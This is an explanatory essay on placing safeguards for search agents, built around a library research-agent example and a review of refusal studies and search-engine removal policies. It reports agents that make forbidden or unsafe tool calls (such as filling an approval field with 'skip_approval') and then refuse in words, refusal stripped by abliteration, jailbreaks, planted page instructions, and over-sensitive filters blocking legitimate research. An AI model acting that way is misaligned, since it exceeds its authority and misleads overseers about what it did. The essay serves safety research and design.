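# Putting safety in the retrieval environment rather than in the agent policy

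## How a search agent works and where a safeguard can sit

A search agent is a language model that writes its own search queries, reads the results and may search again before it answers. It is one form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers with retrieved documents in its input. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell web search as a tool that a programmer can switch on with a few lines of code, so an organisation can offer a search agent to the public without building a search engine.

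A search agent can pass on dangerous material, rely on a false page, or do something nobody asked for. Operators can address these risks in the agent policy or in the environment around the model. The agent policy is the model's trained way of choosing what to say or do, including when to decline a request (a refusal). An environment-side safeguard is any control outside the model on what it can find, read or do, such as a list of forbidden websites or a rule that the agent may not send email. The information available to the policy is quite different from that available to an environment-side safeguard, which depends on where the safeguard sits in the agent's run.

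### A library's research agent

Suppose a public library network offers a research agent to every cardholder, including adults and teenagers. The agent searches the network's licensed articles and the open web, writes a short answer with citations, and can place a hold on a book or email a reading list. Libraries already run simpler versions. Walsh University's *Getting Started with Primo Research Assistant in CavsSEARCH* describes one that turns a student's question into a Boolean query, retrieves up to 30 results from a central index, uses AI to select five, and writes a cited overview.

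Safeguards have already misfired in this setting. Jay Singley, who works in a library serving high school students, tested a sister product called Summon Research Assistant in March and April 2025. Singley reports in *We Couldn't Generate an Answer for your Question* that searches on lynching, the Rwandan genocide and COVID-19 all returned errors. The vendor, Ex Libris, pointed to the policies of an AI provider it did not name. IIT Library's *When AI Shadowbans Research* traces the errors to the content filter of Azure OpenAI, the service that supplied the language model, and says that changing the settings fixed them. Clarivate, which owns Ex Libris, has since acknowledged that the filters could be over-sensitive. So a library can have a safeguard in its pipeline that its staff did not choose and cannot inspect.

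American libraries also rarely start without a filter, because the Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 makes filtering software a condition of some federal funding (Resnick, Hansen and Richardson, 2004, *Calculating Error Rates For Filtering Software*). The requirement covers adults as well as minors, according to the anti-censorship group NCAC.

### One request, stage by stage

A patron types, "Which household cleaning products are dangerous to mix?" A worried parent, a student with a chemistry assignment, and someone who means to hurt a relative could all ask this in the same words.

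The request goes to the model, perhaps through an input filter first. The model and any filter receive the patron's words, but not the patron's age or earlier related questions unless the library's software passes those on.

Next the model writes a query. *Agentic-R* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which the model reasons about what information is missing, issues a query, receives passages, and repeats until it has enough to answer. How much information a query filter has at this point depends on the design. *SafeSearch* (2025), a test suite for search agents unrelated to Google SafeSearch, covers three common designs. The simplest sends the user's exact words to Google, so a query filter has the full question. A tool-calling agent picks its own queries, up to a budget. A deep research system splits the question into sub-queries, runs them, and then decides whether to refine them and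 run another round. In *CMIP-Forge* (2026), a climate research agent, the user's words never reach the search engine.

A query filter in an agent of that kind might receive only "chloramine gas exposure symptoms", without the patron's question or the agent's next query. It can therefore pass a harmful project that has been split into ten innocuous-looking queries. A harmless question can also produce a query that looks alarming in isolation.

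The retriever then picks documents from an index, the stored collection that a search can return. *CMIP-Forge* searches with both a vector that represents the query's meaning and the query's keywords. It takes 50 candidates from each search, merges the two ranked lists, and sends the merged list to a commercial reranking service. If that call fails, the system uses the merged list as it is. This fallback is sensible when the service only scores relevance. If an operator added a safety score to the same step, that score would be missing whenever the call failed, unless the software stopped and returned nothing.

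An index filter can check documents before anyone searches for them, which leaves time for slow methods and human review, but it can't take account of the patron or the question. A filter at the ranking step can use the query as well as the document. Commercial tools mostly offer a cruder control, filtering by website. An allowlist permits the listed sites and forbids the rest; a blocklist does the reverse. OpenAI's *Web search* documentation gives a limit of 100 domains for either list, which could be enough for a health information desk's allowlist but is far too few for a blocklist covering the open web. Anthropic's *Web search tool* accepts only one kind of list per request, and lets an administrator restrict domains for a whole organisation. OpenAI's *web search* settings for agents can also limit a search to saved copies of pages, with no access to the live internet.

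The agent controls some filters at this stage, so they are not environment-side safeguards and give no protection when the agent policy has failed. In *CMIP-Forge*, the agent sets the exclusion lists for each search. In Anthropic's newer search versions, the model writes code that discards irrelevant results before they reach its input. Both features are meant to improve results and save money.

Search results often point to pages that the agent must open separately. *RAVine* (2025) treats search and fetch as the two basic operations. Search takes a query and returns ranked pages, and fetch takes an address and returns the text. Fetching belongs to the tool layer, which includes the software the agent uses to open pages and take actions, and the permissions set there. An index filter does not screen pages that the agent reaches by following a link. Fetching can also leak private data, since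 a model could put a patron's details in the address. For that reason, Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* opens only addresses that the user supplied or that earlier results contained, though Anthropic warns that some risk remains.

The page's text now enters the model's input. *PIPES* (2026) calls checks at this point response-level defences. PromptArmor, one of the defences it compares, looks for planted instructions in the returned text and removes them, or withholds the text if it cannot remove them safely. From this point on, the model has access to both the request and the pages, as few of the controls around it do.

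Finally, the agent answers or acts. An output filter can read only the finished answer, or it can also read the steps that led to it. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) holds back the draft reply and judges it alongside every earlier tool call and result. Its designers put the check there because checking each call would slow the agent noticeably. By then the agent has already acted, so the filter cannot stop an email sent during the run. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, identifies the moment a tool call leaves the system as the last point at which a control can stop an action without having to undo it. The action reviewer in *PIPES* runs just before that moment. It receives the user's request, a limited stretch of the conversation and the proposed call, and rejects calls that the user did not authorise.

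| Stage | Safeguard that can sit there | What it has to go on | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request arrives | Refusal; input filter | The patron's words | The pages; the patron's purpose |
| Model writes a query | Query filter | One query | Usually the request and the other queries |
| Retriever ranks documents | Index filter; site lists | The document or its site; at ranking, also the query | The request |
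| Tool fetches a page | Address rules; site lists | The address | The page's content |
| Text enters the input | Filter on retrieved text | The page, sometimes the request | What the agent will do with it |
| Agent answers | Refusal; output filter | The draft, in some designs the whole run | What the patron does next |
| Agent acts | Tool permissions; action review | The proposed action; a reviewer also has the request | For fixed permissions, the reason for the action |

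Tallam lists seven points where a safeguard can sit, adding the moment when the agent forms a plan and the moment when the system seals its audit record. Tallam rates the planning stage as the most powerful place to intervene, but also the one where current agent software supports intervention least. This ranking is based on argument, and nobody has yet tested the full architecture on a live agent benchmark.

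### Three dangers

A user may want help with something harmful. This can show in the request, in the pattern of requests over weeks, and in the answer. Refusal targets this danger directly, and query and output filters can support it. Removing harmful material from the index helps only where the model cannot already answer from its training.

A retrieved page may contain false claims or instructions planted for the agent. In either case the user has done nothing wrong, so refusing the request would protect nobody, and the evidence of the problem is on the page or in what is known about its source. The two threats need different checks. A detector for hidden instructions will not flag an article that gives wrong advice about mixing bleach, but an index filter or a ranking that favours reliable publishers might catch it.

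The agent may take an unauthorised action because of a planted instruction or an ordinary mistake by the model. In either case, the proposed action doesn't match what the user asked for. Tallam proposes that the system block any action that exceeds the user's authority, however persuasive the text that prompted it, so that the safeguard doesn't depend on detecting planted text. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that such output checks can stop attacks whose inputs look benign, though they require more computation than input checks.

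Permissions on single actions are not always enough. If the library lets its agent both read a patron's borrowing record and send email, the agent could leak the record. OpenAI advises running public web searches and lookups of private records in separate requests, so that no single request can do both.

### Whether the decision belongs in the model

The best-known argument for looking beyond the model comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their main example is phishing. A phishing email is an ordinary email, perhaps a note about an urgent deadline with a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model writing the email never receives. The model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails, including marketing. Without that context, it will therefore help some bad users and turn away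 good ones. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly where attackers use a model's output, which for phishing means email scanners and lists of bad addresses.

They limit the claim in ways that people who quote the title often leave out. The claim is about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents and planted instructions. They exempt material that is objectionable however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They also say that training models for safety has some use.

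Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some interventions make sense at the model level and others at the system or deployment level, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either kind entirely. Given the exemptions, the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. They differ over how many requests are bad enough in every context for a model to refuse without knowing the context.

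Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) give a reason to think the class matters in *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*. They argue that attackers exploit sensitivity to context by presenting harmful requests as educational, so some help, such as detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal, should be off limits whatever the stated purpose. This supports O'Keefe only in part, because they want hard limits in the training data, the model and the surrounding system, on the grounds that refusal training mostly suppresses an ability without removing it. For agents that use sensitive tools, they regard controls outside the model as a primary line of defence.

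If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, refusal by the library's agent will do badly on the cleaning products question, and the pages the agent finds will not help, since they carry no information about why the patron asked. The library would do better to look at accounts over time, because, as they observe, hundreds of queries reveal more about intent than one does. If O'Keefe is right, refusal will work with few mistakes for a narrower set of requests, those with almost no innocent askers, and the library need not rebuild the same judgment outside the model. That may not hold once the model can search, because there is evidence that retrieval weakens refusal.

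A search agent with a fetch tool can now open the link in the phishing example, so it can get part of the context that Narayanan and Kapoor said was missing. A retrieval filter is not a downstream defence in their sense, because it acts before any answer exists, whereas an email scanner acts where the harm would occur. The filter also has less information about the patron than the model does. Their argument gives a library good reason to doubt that refusal will prevent misuse, but no reason to expect that filtering the index will work better. The case for retrieval filters is stronger for misleading pages, because the evidence is in the document.

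### Counting the mistakes

All of these predictions are about error rates. Underblocking is the share of material meant to be blocked that gets through. Overblocking is the share of legitimate material that a filter blocks. The base rate is how common the unwanted material is before any filtering. Suppose the library runs a filter over 10,000 pages, of which 100 ought to be blocked (the numbers are invented, and real filters vary widely):

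| | Should be blocked | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Let through | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate is 1%, underblocking is 10 in 100, or 10%, and overblocking is 198 in 9,900, or 2%. That sounds like a good filter. Yet 198 of the 288 blocked pages, 69%, are legitimate. With base rate *b*, underblocking *u* and overblocking *o*, the share of blocks that are wrong is

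*o*(1 − *b*) / [*o*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *u*)*b*].

If the base rate rises to 20% and the filter stays the same, the share of blocks that are wrong falls to 8%. Resnick and colleagues make the same point with a filter that errs on 1% of each kind of site. Its share of wrong blocks goes from 1% to 50% when legitimate sites become more common in the test set. They advise a library to look at overblocking when it asks whether a filter is too broad. The share of wrong blocks matters when deciding whether to treat a blocked page as a sign that the user was doing something wrong, and 69% is plainly too high for that.

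The base rate also depends on where the filter sits. *The Child Online Protection Act and Internet Content Filtering* collects figures from litigation over an American child protection law. Adult pages made up about 1.1% of the Google and MSN indexes, 1.7% of the pages returned for searches on AOL, MSN and Yahoo, and 14.1% of those returned for queries from the keyword service Wordtracker. The same filter would look much more precise on the Wordtracker results than on the index.

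The same table applies to refusals, with requests in place of pages. A false refusal is a legitimate request that the model declines, and the base rate is the share of harmful requests, which is presumably tiny for a library.

Small error rates also compound when an agent runs many searches and reads many pages. According to Anthropic's documentation, comparative research can take ten or more searches. If a query filter wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate queries, and its errors are independent, a patron's ten-query question has an 18% chance of losing at least one query. The agent may recover by rephrasing. Harmful instructions are also more likely to get through when several pages carry them, because the agent needs to retrieve only one copy. If five pages carry the same instructions and each has an independent 10% chance of slipping past the filter, the chance that at least one gets through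 is 41%. Near-identical copies would tend to pass or fail together, which lowers that figure.

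## How well trained refusal holds when a model can search

Developers teach models to refuse mostly by having people or other models grade their written replies, and most safety tests check those replies too. A search agent also produces queries, page requests and tool calls, and refusal learned from written replies may not extend to these actions.

Running a model as an agent could weaken refusal in several ways. Instructions to search, fetch and summarise may push the agent towards finishing the task rather than asking whether it should. A long task can also spread a harmful aim over steps that each look harmless. *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) reports that alignment that works in a plain model often fails once the model runs as a research agent. The size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the software around it.

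### The same model with and without retrieval

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*. They ran each of five small models without retrieval, as an agent that could consult Wikipedia, and as an agent that could search the open web through DuckDuckGo. They built two versions of the web agent, one with the Agno software framework and one with AutoGen. For the four open models, they also tested a version with refusal removed by abliteration, which finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusing and deletes it from the model without retraining.

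Two of their four benchmarks concern harm. XSTest supplied 200 unsafe prompts on subjects such as violence and fraud, and SafeArena supplied 250 harmful tasks for web agents. These are the refusal rates on XSTest, with a range where the two web agents differed:

| Model | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Open web | Refusal removed, no retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.55–0.82 | 0.06 |
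| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.78–0.83 | 0.75 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.78–0.79 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.85–0.89 | not tested |

Every model refused less once it could retrieve. The abstract describes a steady decline as access widens from Wikipedia to the web, but the table doesn't show one. Llama refused slightly more with the web than with Wikipedia. Qwen refused 55% of the prompts in one web agent and 82% in the other, although both used the same search engine, so the surrounding software accounted for more of the drop than the breadth of the search did. Two vendors could sell a library the same model with quite different refusal rates. (Whether the retrieved pages themselves cause the weakening is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

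A model can also refuse less often without doing more harm. The grading model scored each answer's safety out of 5, and GPT-4o-mini's score on XSTest fell only from 4.93 to between 4.73 and 4.78, so many of the requests it stopped refusing presumably got harmless answers. The larger drop on SafeArena, from 4.59 to about 4.0, is harder to dismiss.

The abstract's stronger claim is that agents built on aligned models often behave more unsafely than models with refusal removed and no retrieval. The main refusal table doesn't support this for harmful requests. No agent in the table refused less often than the stripped version of its own model, and Qwen's stripped version refused 6% of the XSTest prompts, while its worst agent refused 55%. The closest result was Mistral on SafeArena, where one web agent refused 47% and the stripped model refused 46%. One exception appears in an appendix, where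 a Llama agent that used vectors to search Wikipedia by meaning refused 68% of XSTest and 36% of SafeArena, compared with 78% and 54% for the stripped Llama.

The bias benchmarks support the claim better. On reworded questions from the BBQ test, the Llama agents refused 45% to 50% without extra safety instructions, compared with 74% for stripped Llama. The Gemma and Mistral agents also refused less often than their stripped versions. But stripped Mistral still refused 93% of these questions, so the removal had hardly worked, and the Mistral agents' lower rate is weak evidence. Some of the questions also have factual answers. One asks whether men or women are more likely to be victims of domestic violence, and an agent that reasonably looks up the answer instead of refusing lowers its refusal rate.

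Yu and colleagues then tried the easiest fix, a safety instruction telling the agent to consider ethical, legal and safety concerns before writing a query and to check its draft answer afterwards. The results were uneven. On XSTest, Qwen's Agno web agent went from 55% to 77% and Gemma's from 78% to 93%, while Mistral's did not improve. GPT-4o-mini's Wikipedia agent got worse, going from 85% to 76%. On SafeArena, Llama's AutoGen agent returned to the 82% it had scored without retrieval. An operator can add such an instruction in minutes, so it is worth trying, but we can't predict from these results which agents it will help.

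The models in that table are very small by current standards, and size affects how well refusal holds. Yu and colleagues compared four sizes of Gemma on XSTest. The smallest, with 1 billion parameters, had a refusal rate of 99% alone and 68% with Wikipedia. The largest, with 27 billion, had rates of 100% and 94%. On SafeArena, the gap shrank from 58 points in the smallest model to 21 in the largest. They emphasise that the gap never closed, but it shrank by well over half on both benchmarks. A 41-point drop in a 3-billion-parameter model therefore shouldn't be taken as an estimate for a commercial agent in late 2026.

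### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Refusal rates are measured from a model's replies, but an agent can do damage before it replies. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,304 prompts to compare what models write with what they do. The prompts come in matched threes: a plain chat request, a version that offers tools and asks the model to use them, and a version that adds the kind of pressure found in jailbreaks. They cover finance, healthcare, education and law, with tools for tasks such as retrieving a patient's record or changing a grade. Twenty fixed rules determine whether a tool call is unsafe. One rule, for instance, flags a call in which the model fills a required approval field with "skip_approval".

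Their main measure is how often a model with tools made an unsafe call on harmful requests it had refused in chat. Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat, but made an unsafe call on about 150 of those (52%) under ordinary tool prompts. The figure was 29% for Mistral 7B, 23% for Llama 3.1 70B, 13% for Gemma 3 27B and 10% for Command R 7B. Chat refusal rates were a poor guide to this ranking, as Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, at 75% and 76%.

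Command R's 10% is the best headline number but probably not the best result, because the model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used a tool on only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama, so anyone choosing an agent by the headline number would get one that often does nothing.

An instruction to respect safety rules reduced the problem in all five models, from 25% to 3% in Gemma but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen. Gupta and colleagues also found that the internal activity pattern associated with refusal was weaker in the tool setting in four of the five models. Restoring it to its chat level reversed between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, mostly because the model then made no call. Among the calls the models still made, at least 80% remained unsafe. The pattern seems to have more control over whether the model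 acts than over what it does.

The experiment can't separate the effect of having tools from the effect of a different question, because the tool prompts name the tools and also change the wording of the request. None of the tools named in the study is a web search, and the models' tool calls never ran.

The same mismatch can occur within a single run. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models that were at or near the frontier in February 2026 and counted runs in which the final reply refused after the model had attempted a forbidden call. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words in 266 runs and had attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share was 7%. A library agent with this fault would request someone else's loan record, then tell the patron that it cannot disclose that information. An output filter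 that checks only the final reply would pass the run as safe.

Safety instructions helped here too, raising the share of runs with no forbidden attempt from 31% to 73% for GPT-5.2 and from 80% to 95% for Claude. Much of Claude's lead came from not using the tools at all, which happened in 74% of its runs under the neutral prompt. In runs where they used at least one tool, the six models stayed within the rules only 11% to 24% of the time. These rates are low partly because five of the seven scenarios in each field used jailbreak techniques, and in most fields any call to a data-access tool counted as forbidden. Ordinary patrons would produce far fewer violations.

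There is also evidence in the other direction, since a task with many steps gives a model more than one chance to refuse. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) tested agents that operate a phone. GPT-5.4 refused 38% of tasks at the first step and 76% at any point during the task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 4% and 14%. But most of the commercial agents rarely reacted when an ordinary-looking action hid the harm. Gemini refused 1.4% of fraud and scam tasks at the first step, compared with 7.2% of harassment tasks.

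### The format of the tool descriptions

An agent's input specifies each tool's name, purpose and arguments, usually in JSON, a structured notation. *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this notation itself weakens refusal. In its tests, Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% of the same requests as an agent.

A test to find the cause measured how well the model's internal refusal signal separated harmful requests from harmless ones. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The chatbot scored 0.927. Adding a description of the agent's role barely changed the score, adding instructions for using tools lowered it to 0.891, and adding the tool specifications lowered it to 0.740. A chatbot prompt padded to the same length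 scored 0.916, which rules out length as the main cause.

Pan and colleagues then varied format and content separately. When they rewrote the specifications as plain text with the same meaning, the score recovered to 0.885. When they kept the JSON but replaced its words with nonsense, the score reached only 0.776. Qwen3-8B and Mistral 7B showed the same pattern. They suggest that training has taught models to associate this notation with taking action. They also subtracted the internal change that the format produces in Llama, and refusal rose from 5% to 47.5%. Doubling the strength of this intervention made 78% of the outputs unusable, so it is impractical to deploy, but the rise in refusal is good evidence that the format has a causal role in that model.

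Their practical remedy, SafeKeep, judges safety in a separate step. The same model first receives the request and plain-text descriptions of the tools, and answers only whether carrying out the request would be unsafe. If it answers no, the request goes to the ordinary agent with the original tool specifications. If it answers yes, the software withholds the tools and starts the reply with a refusal for the model to complete. On AgentHarm, a benchmark with 176 harmful requests and 176 matched harmless ones, SafeKeep raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests across four models from 23.8% to 70.6%.

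How much of that gain comes from the plain text, and how much from asking a separate question at all? Pan and colleagues ran a control in which the judging step kept the JSON:

| Model | Refusal, no judging step | Judge given JSON | Judge given plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.0% | 6.2% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.3% | 36.9% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.3% | 70.5% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.6% | 66.4% | 57.4% |

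The format accounts for nearly all of Llama's improvement, while most of the improvement in the two commercial models came from the separate step. GPT-5.4 mini refused more harmful requests with the JSON judge, but its overall accuracy was lower (61.6% against 72.2%), which suggests that it was also refusing many harmless requests.

SafeKeep also made the agents worse at handling harmless requests. Its average accuracy of 79.6% and refusal rate of 70.6%, on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, imply that the agents handled about 89% of the harmless ones correctly, down from about 98% without the safeguard. This assumes that a harmful request counts as correctly handled only when the agent refuses it. A nine-point drop is large for a library, where nearly every request is harmless.

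SafeKeep has features of both kinds of safeguard. The software enforces the decision, as an environment-side safeguard would, but the agent policy still makes it, under better conditions. If the model misreads a request in the first step, it may well misread it in the second.

### Retraining the agent

One reason to repair the policy is that the model has access to both the request and the retrieved pages. Another is that it can respond more usefully than by blocking. If a user asks how to track a person without consent, the model can explain the law and suggest where to get help.

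In October 2025, Zhan and colleagues developed a training method along these lines called *SafeSearch*, which is separate from the test suite of the same name. They first measured the problem on 919 harmful requests, with Wikipedia as the index. Qwen2.5-7B gave a harmful answer to 16% of them when it answered alone and to 29% as a search agent. When the software always retrieved documents, using the user's own words as the query, the figure was 44%. The agent presumably did better because it could choose not to search. Training the agent further for correct answers alone made it more useful but raised its harmful rate to 32%. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen, the gap was small, at 10.5% without search and 11.8% with it.

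The SafeSearch training method works by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and shifts towards those that earn more reward:

1. The training set mixes 79,168 ordinary questions with 12,204 harmful prompts. On an ordinary question, the model earns 1 point if its final answer matches the known one and nothing if it doesn't.
2. On a harmful prompt, a second model judges the final answer. An unsafe answer earns −1.5. A safe answer earns between 1 and 4 depending on how helpful it is, so a bare refusal earns less than a reply with legal context or a safer alternative.
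3. The judge also rates each search query. A safe query earns 1 and an unsafe one −3.5, for up to three queries, and each later query counts for 10% less than the one before it.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model towards higher totals, while a penalty keeps it close to its starting point. Only the words that the model wrote count in the adjustment, and the retrieved pages do not.

In the main version, the total for a properly formatted answer to a harmful prompt is

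*R* = 0.5 × [*A* + 0.01 × (*v*₁ + 0.9*v*₂ + 0.81*v*₃)],

where *A* is the score for the answer and each *v* is the score for a query, or zero if the agent made no such query. Suppose the agent makes one search and then gives a safe answer worth 3. If the query was safe, the total is 0.5 × 3.01, or about 1.51. If it was unsafe, the total is 0.5 × 2.965, or about 1.48. The difference is tiny, yet it mattered. Without the query reward, the trained agent's harmful rate on the 919 requests was 8.9%, and with it the rate was 2.2%. A likely reason is that the reward attaches to the query itself, so the algorithm doesn't have to infer from the final score which step went wrong.

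The 7B agent gave over 90% fewer harmful answers than the agent trained for usefulness alone on all three test sets. The rate fell from 32.4% to 2.2% on the first set, from 36.3% to 0.2% on the second, and from 87.3% to 1.9% on the third, which consists of jailbreak prompts. Accuracy on ordinary questions held steady or rose slightly. All three rates are well below those of the original model without search, so the training did more than undo the damage from retrieval. The 3B agent improved much less. Its harmful answers fell by 72%, 76% and 45%, and it still gave a harmful answer to almost half of the jailbreak prompts.

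The same experiments give the best evidence for working on the policy first. Zhan and colleagues tried two filters on the agent trained only for usefulness. Skipping unsafe queries lowered its harmful rate on the first set from 32.4% to 30.5%, and removing unsafe documents lowered it only to 31.7%. Both filters helped little, though a 2018 copy of Wikipedia probably contains little for a document filter to remove.

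Several limitations make the 90% figure somewhat less reliable. GPT-OSS-20B assigned the rewards in training and also graded the final tests, so the agent may have partly learned to write answers that this model scores highly. The training prompts came from the same collection as the jailbreak test. Zhan and colleagues also say that they could not test models above 7B, and that a Wikipedia index may not capture the difficulties of the open web.

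The trained agent also searched far less. On the first set of harmful requests it searched 22% of the time, against 73% for the agent trained for usefulness alone, and on the second set 5% against 69%. Declining to search is sensible when the question is about kidnapping, but it would be a bad response to the patron who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The reported results can't show how often the agent would decline to search for innocent questions that sound dangerous, because the harmless questions tested were trivia and general knowledge.

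Most libraries also cannot apply the method themselves. An organisation that rents a commercial model can change the instructions and the surrounding software, but it usually has to wait for the vendor to retrain the model.

### Tests on current models

No public test appears to compare a current frontier model with its web search on and off. The closest is *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, October 2026), which tested four OpenAI models inside five software packages for scientific research. Each combination received 50 requests to make a chemical more harmful, and an attack succeeded if any of three attempts at a request produced a harmful answer.

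GPT-5.2 complied with 2% of the plain requests on its own, and with 2%, 4%, 20%, 24% and 72% inside the five packages. None of the packages raised the rate for GPT-6-Luna, the newest of the four models. That could mean newer training carries over better to agents, though with 50 requests each one changes the rate by two percentage points, and the models all come from a single family. But an attack that rewrites the request in light of the model's earlier replies succeeded on 2% of requests against GPT-6-Luna alone and on 8% to 30% inside the packages. Lee and colleagues can't tell which part of the software is responsible for the increases, since the packages change the instructions, the tools and the number of model calls together.

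According to developers' own reports, refusal has improved in some releases and weakened in others. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer runs. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and that the safety instructions in Anthropic's chat product improved its responses. A library building its own agent would have to write its own safety instructions. In tests of cyber-related coding requests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

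A refusal rate measured on last year's model, or on this year's model in a chat window, is therefore weak evidence of how often a library's agent will refuse. Lee and colleagues recommend repeating the safety tests on the complete agent whenever the model, instructions, tools or surrounding software change, with the plain model as a baseline. For a search agent, that means sending the same harmful and harmless requests with search on and off, and checking the queries and tool calls as well as the replies.

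## What search engines remove, demote and label, and under what rules

Search companies were dealing with harmful pages long before they had models that could refuse requests. Bing still lets people enter any query, according to Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results*. Search engines rely mainly on environment-side safeguards, which change the results a query returns. Google and Microsoft publish their rules for these safeguards, along with figures on some kinds of removal.

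### From removal to limits on suggestions

The actions below run roughly from strongest to mildest.

| Action | Who triggers it | What the searcher sees | What the site owner can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from results | Rights holders, victims, child protection bodies, the company's reviewers | Often a notice at the foot of the page | Send a counter-notice or appeal |
| Delisting in one country | Authorities or people who report illegal content there | Missing results in that country, sometimes with a notice | Contest the decision with the company or in court |
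| Delisting for one name | The person named | A general notice | Contact the search company |
| Optional filter | The searcher, a parent, a school, a network administrator, or a default | Missing results or blurred images | Fix the page and request a review |
| Demotion | Ranking software, or staff who find manipulation | The page lower down, with no notice | Improve the site |
| Warning or crisis message | The wording of the query, or a known risk on a site | A message beside or above the results | Remove the cause, such as malware |
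| Limits on suggested queries | The company's software and staff | Fewer suggestions | Very little |

Search engines remove pages outright on fairly narrow grounds. Google says it removes child sexual abuse imagery, some kinds of personal information, spam, pages whose owners want them removed, and content it must remove by law. Bing relies partly on other organisations' judgment. It removes pages that the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and similar bodies in the United States and Germany identify as hosting child abuse imagery. In the United States, it also blocks online pharmacies on the Food and Drug Administration's public warning list.

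Some of these decisions depend on information that isn't on the page. Google can detect abuse imagery automatically because, in most countries, it is illegal wherever it appears. But Google can't tell whether a website has a licence to show a film, so it waits for the rights holder to complain. An index filter for an agent would have the same problem with any material whose harm depends on facts outside the document.

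Google often acts worldwide against pages that break its own policies, but typically acts only in the country concerned when a page breaks only a local law. For example, it removes illegal glorification of the Nazi party from its German service and unlawful insults to religion from its Indian one.

European privacy law adds a narrower kind of removal, often called the right to be forgotten. A person can ask a search company to drop results about them that are inadequate, irrelevant or excessive, and the company weighs the request against the public interest. Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law* explains that the page disappears only from searches for the person's name. Someone who searches for the same events without the name can still find it. Bing gives notice of these removals through a link at the foot of every results page in the affected countries, presumably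 because a notice only on one person's results would reveal that they had asked.

One country's rules can also affect searches in another. *Bada Bing, Bada Boom* (Knockel and Ruan, 2022) documented Chinese political censorship of Bing's suggested queries in North America. An organisation that rents a search service may therefore inherit rules from places where it has no users.

Google's optional SafeSearch filter has three settings. "Filter" blocks explicit results and is the default when Google's systems indicate that the searcher may be under 18. "Blur", the default for everyone else, hides explicit images but can still show explicit text and links. "Off" shows everything. Bing's filter, also called SafeSearch, usually defaults to restricting explicit images but not explicit text. The usual adult defaults therefore filter little explicit text, and search agents read mostly text.

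Owners of wrongly filtered sites have to find the problem themselves. The search consultant Glenn Gabe, in *Google SafeSearch and SEO*, knows of no message that tells owners they have been filtered. Google's *What to do if your site is incorrectly flagged as explicit* lists sex education sites, lingerie shops and massage sites among those its software may misclassify. An age check that blocks Google's crawler can also get a whole site filtered. Google tells owners to search for their own pages with SafeSearch off and then on. If they find and fix a fault, Google tells them to wait two to three months before requesting a review, because its software can take that long to process the change.

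Demotion can reach far more pages than removal. Google describes good ranking as its most effective protection, since removing pages one at a time can't keep up with trillions of them. It also demotes whole sites that attract many valid copyright complaints. Bing treats sites that promote methods of suicide, or claim to sell opioids, as having low authority. Bing can intervene further when manipulators push poor pages to the top of the results on a subject with few good ones.

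When a query shows a clear intent to find low-quality or harmful material that Bing would otherwise demote, Microsoft aims to return relevant results, sometimes with a warning. The policy therefore does much more to prevent accidental exposure than to stop someone who is looking for such material.

The mildest actions neither remove nor demote results. Bing adds links to suicide prevention services when a query suggests that the searcher may be at risk, and puts warnings on links to sites with malware. It also keeps harmful or offensive phrases out of its suggested queries.

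Google has much stricter rules for material it presents in a special format, such as information panels, suggested queries and results read aloud. This material must not contradict medical consensus or directly help someone cause serious and immediate harm. Neither rule applies to ordinary web results. Google reasons that people may take the special presentation as a sign of quality. An agent's written answer is closer to a result read aloud than to a list of links, so an operator who wants to borrow a content policy should start with these stricter rules.

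### How often removal requests are wrong

Copyright complaints are by far the largest category in the published counts. Microsoft's *Copyright Content Removal Requests* reports that rights holders asked Bing to remove 254.7 million links between January and June 2026, and that Bing accepted 99.71% of them. Microsoft's *Bing EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* lists 31 orders from EU governments over the same six months.

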